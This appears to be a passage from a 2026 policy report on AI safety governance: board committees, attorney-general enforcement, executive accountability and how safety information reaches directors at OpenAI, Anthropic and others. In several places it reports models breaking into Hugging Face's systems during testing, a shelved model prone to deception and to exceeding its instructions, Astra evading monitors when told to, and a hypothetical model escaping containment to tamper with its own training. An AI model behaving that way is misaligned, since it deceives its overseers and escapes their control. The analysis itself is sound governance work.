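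It is also unclear how much control the committee has before a release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, so a power limited to releases would not have prevented the breach. The memorandum seems to grant broader power, since the committee oversees model development as well as deployment and can require "mitigation measures—up to and including halting the release" of a model. Kolter's committee could reasonably read this as letting it stop a dangerous test. OpenAI might reply that the wording allows nothing more severe than halting a release, and that stopping research would be more severe.

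### How an attorney general could enforce the agreements

An attorney general would have the easiest case if executives openly defied the committee, for example by releasing a model it had voted to halt. Bonta could then sue in the Superior Court in San Francisco, which both sides have accepted for disputes, and ask for an order withdrawing the model. That order would be the main remedy, because the memorandum sets no fines. OpenAI couldn't cancel the memorandum to avoid this, because cancellation requires written consent from both sides.

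Both attorneys general also have general powers over charities, which don't depend on the 2025 agreements. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that for OpenAI, this means "all of humanity". Jennings could therefore ask a Delaware court to act against Foundation directors who had betrayed the mission, which an ordinary member of the public could not do.

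Bonta's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information. If the company had misled him, he could try to reopen the restructuring. That would be hard, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and a court would be very reluctant to undo a structure that investors had put so much money into.

Cases about directors' reasons would be much harder to win. An attorney general could prove a violation fairly easily if internal emails showed that directors approved a risky model to meet a revenue target, but if the minutes recorded a discussion of the model's benefits for medicine, the attorney general would have to show that the discussion was a pretence. Claims against the directors of ordinary companies are difficult for the same reason.

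Enforcement also depends on the California Attorney General learning of problems. The Attorney General can meet members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. The memorandum does not guarantee meetings with the safety committee or copies of its minutes. The Attorney General may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control, not a model's safety tests.

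His office is investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The investigation could become the first real test of the agreements, since investigators could ask whether executives told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If they rely mainly on SB 53 or other laws, the agreements could remain untested.

### What the committee has done with its powers

When the agreements were new, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the committee had ever refused anything. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had halted a release, because the committee's proceedings were confidential. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

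Kolter gave a fuller answer under oath in May 2026, as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, and it partly answers Weissman. But Kolter did not disclose which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay could be a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for a stronger safeguard. OpenAI had released more than ten models in the twenty months since the committee gained its powers, so formal delays were uncommon.

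The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. OpenAI's executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they were already willing to accept. A dispute over a valuable model with a fixed launch date would reveal more about the committee's authority than several delays that everyone supported.

The committee's decisions became more important on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said that only a group of testers would initially have access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

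The committee could have halted Astra's release even if every threshold in the framework had permitted it. The model was released, so the committee at least chose not to stop it. Before the launch, Not For Private Gain had objected that OpenAI's framework still contained no safeguards designed for models at this level. Kolter and his colleagues therefore had to judge without an agreed standard whether the new protections were good enough, which makes the quality of their judgement more important than the committee's formal powers.

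On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before the planned launch (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

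Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without a government telling it to, and argues that a private company should not be responsible for such choices. Public accounts attribute the decision to the company, and an executive, not the committee, explained it. Kolter's committee may have pressed for the cancellation, or executives may have decided before it needed to act. The episode is therefore better evidence that OpenAI will cancel a release for safety reasons than that its directors can force it to.

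### The September 2026 compliance review

The most thorough outside check on the agreements comes from critics of the restructuring. Lawyers and policy specialists at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and at Encode, two nonprofits, wrote a compliance review in September 2026 for the Not For Private Gain campaign. They compared each undertaking with OpenAI's announcements, press reports and the testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. They had no access to the committee's papers or the unpublished contracts.

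| Rating | Undertakings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's approval right; the chair's right to attend board meetings |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Company board committees made up only of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; staff and resources; a majority of independent directors |
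| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board; the yearly report |

The reviewers could confirm only a quarter of the undertakings from public evidence. The rating "presumed compliant" generally meant they had seen no sign of a violation, which is a weak finding when the relevant documents are secret. They rated the committee's approval right "presumed compliant" without knowing whether the contract that creates it was still in force.

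The three most critical ratings also rest on thin evidence. Those reviewers doubted that OpenAI was following the mission-only rule because of the year's incidents, above all the Hugging Face breach. The breach showed serious failures of monitoring and containment, but it does not show that the directors broke the rule, because staff can make such mistakes even if no director weighed stockholders' profits.

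The reviewers accept that OpenAI meets the independence requirement on a narrow reading, because Altman is the only manager on the company's board. But they object that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six, D'Angelo, was a founding member of the safety committee and runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he held shares in the chip company Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A person with these interests may still judge a model fairly, but a committee meant to decide without regard to money would be more convincing if its members had no such interests.

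The complaint about staff is stronger. All the committee's members were part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it announced worked mainly on grants and general operations. It also had no chief executive. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the reviewers, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

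The reviewers also asked OpenAI to define "safety and security" and to publish the document that sets out the committee's authority. They asked whether the committee had been involved in decisions before the Hugging Face breach, and whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The answer about the Pentagon would help show how far the committee's oversight extends, because a military contract could affect how dangerous a model is in practice, but executives might treat it as an ordinary sale.

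### OpenAI's answers and later changes

OpenAI has answered some of these criticisms, mostly in court and in interviews. Taylor testified in May that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Kolter described several safety teams in the company, totaling about 200 people, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) trial coverage. OpenAI has also said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. When the agreements were announced, however, the company did not respond to a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

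Taylor has a point that it would be wasteful for the Foundation to duplicate the work of 200 people, but all of those people ultimately report to the executives whom the committee is supposed to check. Two or three technical specialists who answered only to Kolter could examine test results, repeat a few important tests and tell the committee members which questions to ask. This would cost almost nothing compared with training a model.

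The memorandum requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs to support its mission. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this legal requirement when it says that the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff the committee properly. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is necessary, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation can therefore get specialists for the committee by insisting on them, and if the committee still has none, the Foundation's board bears much of the responsibility.

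Paul Christiano, who filled the second Foundation-only seat on 9 September, also joined the committee, which is the largest change since the review. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warns that these are rough personal estimates.

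Christiano's expertise addresses part of the complaint about staff. He has spent years studying how AI systems can deceive the people who train them, so he can question executives about test results that other directors would have to take on trust. But he cannot replace a permanent staff, and he has one vote on a committee that had four members before he joined. He also asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee's confidentiality makes that standard difficult to apply to its work.

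OpenAI's yearly report is an obvious place for some of this evidence. The first report was due in late October 2026, counting from the restructuring, and had not appeared when the review came out. The reviewers proposed eight topics for it, including when the committee had delayed models, what resources it had received and how executives had informed it of incidents. The memorandum doesn't require any of these topics, so OpenAI could comply by describing its progress toward the mission in general terms, without mentioning the committee.

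Despite these doubts, the committee is a clear improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Even the critics, in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), called the final terms "a substantial improvement" but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### Board committees at other developers

Any board of directors can stop a release. OpenAI's committee differs because executives must brief it on major releases, it can act without the agreement of the company's board, and its members are not allowed to consider stockholders' returns in their decisions.

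Other developers describe their arrangements in their safety frameworks and in proxy statements, the documents that listed companies send stockholders before annual meetings. The table's entries for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon describe their arrangements in 2024 and 2025.

| Developer | Directors who oversee AI risk | Stated power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation | May require safeguards or halt a release |
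| Anthropic | Full board, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | None; reviews policy on responsible AI |
| Alphabet | Audit and Compliance Committee | None; reviews the company's major risks |
| Meta | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee | None; reviews the company's major risks |
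| Amazon | Full board and its existing committees | None; receives reports |
| SpaceX | No committee named in xAI's 2025 risk framework | None |

Anthropic's arrangement is the closest to OpenAI's, but its safety policy assigns safety oversight to the whole board. Every director therefore has to take part, which may suit a board of only seven, but no smaller group of directors has the specific job of studying the evidence on each model. Anthropic's directors also usually get involved after the executives have decided, while OpenAI's committee can intervene before a release.

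Directors at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have to divide their attention between AI and many other subjects. An audit committee has to examine financial statements, tax, lawsuits and cybersecurity, often in a handful of meetings a year, and companies choose many of its members for their knowledge of accounting. These directors could ask useful questions about whether the company follows its safety framework, but they would be poorly placed to decide whether a particular model could help someone build a biological weapon.

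Investors have tried to make some of these responsibilities more explicit. In 2024, Alphabet's stockholders voted on a proposal to add AI to the audit committee's charter, and Amazon's voted on one to create a separate AI committee. Both boards opposed the proposals, arguing that existing arrangements were sufficient, and both proposals failed. Alphabet's founders had enough votes to decide the outcome there. Amazon has no controlling stockholder, but its proposal still received only about a tenth of the votes.

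The EU's Code of Practice is unlikely to change this, because the existing committees at Amazon, Google and Microsoft could fill the oversight role it describes without having any power over releases.

The companies have reasonable arguments against a committee like OpenAI's. A company that releases dozens of AI products each year can't send every one to part-time directors, and executives might take less responsibility for safety if they expected a committee to catch their mistakes. A company could avoid most of these problems by having the committee review only models that cross a danger threshold in its safety framework. There should be only a few such models each year, and an independent decision would be most valuable for them.

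SpaceX has disclosed the least. xAI's 2025 risk framework, published before xAI became part of SpaceX, proposed assigning "risk owners" inside the company for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but gave directors no role in release decisions. Musk's voting power would also make a strong committee difficult to sustain at SpaceX.

Meta's 2019 privacy settlement suggests a partial solution, because it shows that a regulator can put an independent committee on the board of a company that its founder controls. Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The settlement also required an independent privacy committee of the board and made its members harder to remove, specifically to limit Zuckerberg's control over privacy decisions. The committee's task is to protect users'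 data, so it has no general power over dangerous models. The FTC [served OpenAI and Anthropic with demands for documents about their safety incidents in October 2026], and a settlement with either could include a similar requirement.

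## Named executives and internal approval bodies

Executives usually decide whether a model is safe enough to release, even at companies whose directors can overrule them. Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and a designated safety officer, and OpenAI gives it to its chief executive or a delegate. Other large developers mostly assign it to councils or to "senior leadership", which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who would be accountable for a mistake.

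### What makes an executive accountable

Almost every developer with a safety framework describes someone in the company as accountable for safety. In practice this means little unless the arrangement has five features:

- A particular person holds the job, and people outside the company can find out who it is.
- The company has defined the decision, such as whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold.
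- That person can refuse, and the refusal stands unless someone more senior openly overrules it.
- The person writes down the reasons at the time.
- Someone who decides carelessly loses something, such as pay or the job.

Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer from section 3, releases a model that later helps criminals shut down a power grid. If Halden's policy assigned the release decision to "leadership", each executive could say another had made it. If nobody recorded the reasons, investigators could not tell whether the executives misjudged the evidence or never looked at it.

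The penalty should depend on how carefully the person decided as well as on the outcome. An executive who studied the tests and was unlucky deserves more lenient treatment than one who ignored a failed safeguard. Punishing every bad outcome would also teach staff to leave bad news out of written records.

American law now leaves developers to decide whether to name a responsible executive or set up an internal approval body. New York enacted a requirement that they designate senior personnel but dropped it almost immediately.

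### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In its first safety framework in 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and GovAI notes that the next few versions kept the post. The February 2026 rewrite weakened the company's commitment to pause but also kept the post. The current policy is version 3.4, in effect since July (Anthropic, 2026).

The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure safety work has enough resources. The officer also receives complaints about breaches and interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, must both approve the company's Risk Reports.

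Read literally, this gives the officer a veto. But the policy's governance rules don't explain what happens if Amodei and the officer disagree, and they don't protect the officer from dismissal. Amodei could presumably replace an officer who kept refusing.

Anthropic does better at recording its reasons. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also review in the report whether any decision since the previous report to let staff use a risky new model still seems reasonable. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so the executives know that many well-informed colleagues will read their reasoning.

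The officer has some influence over how much of this reasoning Anthropic publishes promptly. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If the officer decides that a new model does not meet that description, Anthropic can leave a full account of its risks until the next Risk Report, though it would still publish a system card, its usual document on a new model's tests.

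The trust can now check some of these judgements. In April 2026, Anthropic let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). An employee's complaint about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one director.

The policy defines the officer's duties without naming the officer. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Amodei would find a co-founder much harder to sideline than a hired compliance manager. But a chief science officer may help direct the research that creates the risks, so Anthropic might need another executive for the monitoring role in the EU's Code.

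Amodei also announces some of the largest safety decisions himself. On 30 November 2026 he said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Since April, the company's policy has stated explicitly that it may pause development even when not required to. This lets executives respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the thresholds were written. A voluntary pause may also be easier to end than one triggered by a written threshold.

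### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the company's leadership, which decides whether to take the advice. Staff first send the group a Capabilities Report on what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well each protection works, and how much risk remains.

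The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. Its proposals are supposed to be as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership might not reappoint a member who often recommends delay. Leadership can also decide without the group, because under the framework the group cannot "filibuster".

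OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because a group that could delay a release forever by withholding its opinion would have a veto without any responsibility for using it. But the framework as written lets Altman skip the group on the first day. A deadline would solve the problem. For example, OpenAI could let Altman decide alone only if the group hadn't given its opinion within ten working days.

The company must document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. Staff could therefore notice if Altman released a model against the group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them.

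The framework does not list the group's members, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether Altman or a delegate decides on a particular model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not clarify this and refers readers to the older document for details. The newer document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, although OpenAI develops its models mainly in California.

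OpenAI has since promised better records. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case would be most useful for accountability if it named the person who accepted it.

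### Google DeepMind's councils and the roles at other developers

Google DeepMind has two internal councils. In 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which studies the dangers of very capable AI and recommends safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led work on responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects.

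Both councils have publicly known leaders, which is more than most developers disclose. But under the company's February 2025 framework, either council, or a separate compliance council at Google, might approve the response to a dangerous capability. The September version allowed general release only after an appropriate governance body had accepted a safety case, without specifying which body. Outsiders therefore know what the councils must examine, but can't tell whether Legg, Ibrahim or somebody at Google would have approved a particular model.

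Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. It doesn't specify which officers these are. The officers or their delegates must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model could do. This duty is useful because it gives them a reason to ask how staff tested the model.

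Meta's 2025 framework let a leadership team approve a model or require more tests or safeguards. Amazon's framework requires its testers to report any model that crosses a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The security chief's involvement matters because the senior vice president would be judging their own team's product. xAI's 2025 plan to assign "risk owners" for particular dangers would have made responsibility clearer, but the plan didn't name any.

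The entries below for the last five developers describe their 2025 arrangements.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Is the person publicly named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts, with comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Chief executive, yes; the policy does not name the officer |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee; the board | Chief executive, yes; any delegate, no |
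| Google DeepMind | Staff, through a safety case | One of several councils | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Council leaders, yes; the council that decides, no |
| Microsoft | Staff responsible for the assessment | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Chief executive and board | No |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg | No |
| Amazon | Testing team | Senior leadership | Chief executive and board | No |
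| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Elon Musk | No |

Anthropic comes closest to having all the features of accountability, because its officer must make a defined decision and give reasons for it. OpenAI's process is nearly as detailed, but the people who know most about the danger cannot refuse approval. The other companies may have stronger arrangements than they describe publicly.

### How OpenAI approved Astra

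OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much of a release decision the public can follow. In less than a month, the company published four announcements about the model, its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Missing from the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level | Who made the finding |
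| 7 August | It tightened security and paused Astra work that did not meet the new standard | Who ordered the pause |
| 28 August | It restarted a large training run for future versions | Who judged the new controls good enough |
| 1 September | It confirmed the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release | What the Safety Advisory Group recommended |
| 3 September | It released the model | Whether Altman or a delegate gave the final approval |

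The date of the original finding is slightly unclear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company reached its conclusion "last night". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the date as 7 August. The difference hardly matters for safety, but a record signed by a named official would have settled the date.

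The evidence for the finding was strong. OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

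OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development as well as before release. The company encrypted stored copies of Astra, isolated its test environments and monitored every use of the model that involved software tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that versions of the model had to pass an alignment test before staff could use them widely as coding agents. For customers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities and added a system that can stop unauthorized activity.

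Whoever approved Astra's release also accepted some remaining risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left other safeguards to catch the rest, about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. A sensible person could have approved the model on this evidence or asked for several more weeks of work.

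The framework has a stricter rule for models like this, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a commitment to pause development. OpenAI took narrower steps. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, held its largest planned run for longer and stopped Astra work that fell short of the new controls. Smaller-scale training and other work that met the controls continued.

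OpenAI could argue that the rule never required a complete halt because the company had specified the new controls by the time it announced the finding, which is a possible reading. But the framework gives little detail about what a Critical standard must contain, and Altman or his delegate makes the final decision on such questions. The same person could therefore decide what the standard was, whether Astra met it and whether to release the model.

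Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the test results and the safeguards. OpenAI did not mention the group in any of the four announcements, or name the person who approved the release. The Safety and Security Committee did not stop the release.

OpenAI could name the final approver, and disclose whether the advisory group agreed, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. There are good reasons to keep some other names private. Hackers could target the engineers who know how Astra's safeguards work, and junior reviewers may speak more freely if they don't expect their advice to be published. These reasons don't apply to the final approver, who is either a well-known chief executive or a senior colleague.

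### Changes in OpenAI's safety leadership

OpenAI reorganised its safety work at about the time it was testing Astra. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) gives more detail on the disputed *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

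An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". In both accounts, different people lead the work on different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

This matters because some risks span more than one specialty. A model that is good at both hacking and AI research might break into the systems meant to contain it and then interfere with its own training. A cyber specialist and a self-improvement specialist could each find their half of that risk tolerable, so someone has to consider the two together. Under OpenAI's account, that person is presumably Jain.

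OpenAI's reply made accountability clearer in one respect by naming the executive who oversees this work, which Constantin notes the company had not done before. Regulators and journalists now know whom to ask, and in September Jain publicly explained why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The timing is less reassuring because, if the *Financial Times* is right, OpenAI changed who was responsible for cyber risk about a week before it made its most serious cyber finding so far. The company's previous head of safety systems also left in 2026. There was turnover in these jobs before 2026 too. Aleksander Madry, who first led the preparedness team, moved to other work at OpenAI in July 2024, and the company was advertising for a new head of preparedness in December 2025.

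Executive departures weaken personal accountability for safety decisions, though they are not evidence that anyone neglected safety. People change jobs often in fast-growing companies, and an executive who approves a safeguard in March and leaves in June will not be there to explain it if it fails in October. Written reasons become more important as turnover rises, because they let a successor at least check the assumptions behind a decision.

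### Pay, signatures and dismissals

These arrangements are weakest on personal consequences for executives. OpenAI's two frameworks and the governance rules in Anthropic's policy do not tie any executive's pay to safety, require an executive to sign a statement that a model is safe, or specify when an executive would be dismissed for a breach. Both companies promise only "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when they confirm a breach. Employment contracts or bonus plans could go further.

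In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small failures to follow its own policy. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic responded by clarifying the policy and extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. Kaplan replaced McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer at around the same time, but McCandlish remained chief technology officer and nothing suggests that the change was a penalty.

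The company found and disclosed the three-day delay itself, then relaxed the rule it had broken. Dismissing somebody over such a short delay would have been disproportionate, but the case illustrates how little executives have to fear from missing a deadline when they can identify and report their own breaches and then relax the rules.

In 2024, after Chinese and Russian hackers had broken into its systems, Microsoft began to base part of its senior executives' pay on progress against its security plans. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus that year and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million, though his total pay still rose to about $79 million. These measures concerned cybersecurity rather than the dangers of AI models, but they show that a developer can link executive pay to a kind of safety.

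Bonuses may be too small to influence the richest executives. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns stock worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A $1 million bonus for careful conduct would be 0.005% of that. A company could make more difference by granting managers stock they can't sell for several years, and cancelling it if they knowingly broke the safety framework. This would not work for founders who already own their shares outright, but most people who run tests and launch products are not founders.

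Although signing a statement takes almost no effort, an executive who had to sign one like that in California's vetoed SB 1047 would probably read the test results more carefully and ask more questions beforehand. But signing could become routine, with lawyers drafting legally safe wording that nobody thinks about. A short explanation, in the executive's own words, of the strongest argument against release would be harder to delegate.

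Employees who raise concerns can also suffer consequences. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the company had earlier given him a warning for sending directors a memo about its weak security, while OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Either way, his account might have made colleagues more reluctant to write such a memo.

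### Can an executive restrain the chief executive?

Many critics doubt that any of these roles can work when the chief executive wants to take the risk. A head of safety depends on the chief executive for a budget, staff and usually a job. The two may also be friends and share the same hopes for the company, and the safety head may own its stock. A safety head in this position might agree that a model is ready without being threatened.

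Under OpenAI's framework, Altman can appoint the advisory group, ignore its advice and proceed without it. Anthropic's joint approval is better, but the officer's veto is weak because Amodei can replace that officer. At Meta and SpaceX, an executive's appeal to the board would go to directors whom Zuckerberg or Musk can remove.

Defenders of internal authority reply that a part-time board is much too slow to handle many dangers. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, its systems alert the safety, security and research teams when a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Directors could not act that quickly. A model like Astra could break into another company's systems before anyone had arranged a call with five of them.

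People close to the work also know which questions to ask. An engineer may recognise that a model passed a test only because the test was too easy, while a director would see a good score. An internal reviewer can ask for a small change in the first week of a project, when it is easy to make, instead of opposing a finished product that the company has already promised to customers.

This is a convincing case for letting staff stop work, but a much weaker answer to the critics, because an engineer who pauses a runaway test is restraining the model, which Altman would normally welcome. The harder situation comes later, when the safety staff want to keep the project on hold and the chief executive wants to resume.

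A company could set different rules for stopping a risky activity and for resuming it. The head of safety, or even the engineer on call, could stop the activity immediately without anyone else's approval. If the head of safety still objected after a few days, the chief executive could resume it only with the written consent of an independent director. The board would then need to meet only for real disagreements, which should be rare.

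Such a rule would occasionally waste money, since an overcautious safety head could delay a harmless model until a director responded. For a product earning $400 million a month, a week's delay would postpone about $100 million in revenue. But the chief executive would have to persuade only one reasonable outsider, and if he or she couldn't, the objection probably deserved consideration. The safety head would also need the protection from dismissal that EU banking law gives heads of risk management at large banks.

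## How safety information reaches the board

Directors can stop a dangerous project only if they know about it. At frontier developers, executives write or approve most of what directors read about safety, so critics usually worry that executives will hide bad news from the board. In the most serious known incident of 2026, the warning signs may not even have reached executives. OpenAI staff saw them about eight weeks before the company realised that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the people leading its incident response did not know what their colleagues had seen.

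Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, and that directors learned of it on Twitter. ChatGPT was not especially dangerous, but the board could not have prevented the release of a dangerous model that it learned about only after launch.

### Four channels to the board

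| Channel | Who writes | Who can edit | How often it reaches directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management reports | Executives and their staff | Executives | Before major releases at OpenAI; every three to six months at Anthropic |
| Internal audit | Auditors employed by the company | The head of audit, usually after managers have commented on a draft | Typically every quarter |
| Staff reports that bypass management | The employee with the concern | Nobody, if the employee writes straight to a director | Whenever an employee writes; at least quarterly under SB 53 |
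| Outside assessments | The assessor | The company may ask for redactions in the public version | Usually once, at the end of a project |

Management reports can be the most comprehensive source of safety information, because executives can ask any employee for it. They can also mislead directors without anyone lying. Suppose testers at Halden, the imaginary developer, find that a safeguard against biological misuse fails in 8 out of 100 attempts. Their manager reports that it fails "in a minority of cases". The head of research writes that it "performs well, with known gaps", and the chief executive tells the risk committee that safeguards are "on track". Each statement is defensible, but the directors never learn the failure rate.

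Anthropic partly guards against this by sending directors and trustees the internal criticism of each Risk Report, so they can see which objections the executives rejected. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee relies more on executives' briefings because it has no known staff of its own.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, without going through their managers. No law required this at the time, but SB 53 now meets part of the request by requiring an anonymous reporting channel.

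Such a channel suits an employee who suspects wrongdoing. It is less useful to someone who has noticed something odd in a test and does not know whether it matters. A test result like this turned out to matter a great deal at OpenAI in 2026, but few people would file a formal complaint about one.

### The case for internal audit

Internal auditors can look for problems that nobody has reported. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued that they should have a role in AI safety. He reasoned that directors are responsible for a company's risks but cannot personally check whether managers control those risks, and that internal auditors can check on their behalf.

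Schuett thinks AI developers particularly need auditors because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, the risks are hard to assess, and developers did not seem to follow established practice in managing those risks. Auditors could find safety procedures that don't work and help directors understand the risks more accurately. Whistleblowers could also report concerns to them.

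He concedes that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. For frontier models, the most serious of these problems seems to be that auditors may lack the necessary skill. An auditor with a background in accounting could easily check whether a test was run before a launch, but probably couldn't judge whether the test was hard enough. A developer could lend the audit team a safety researcher for a year, though that researcher might then be lenient with future colleagues.

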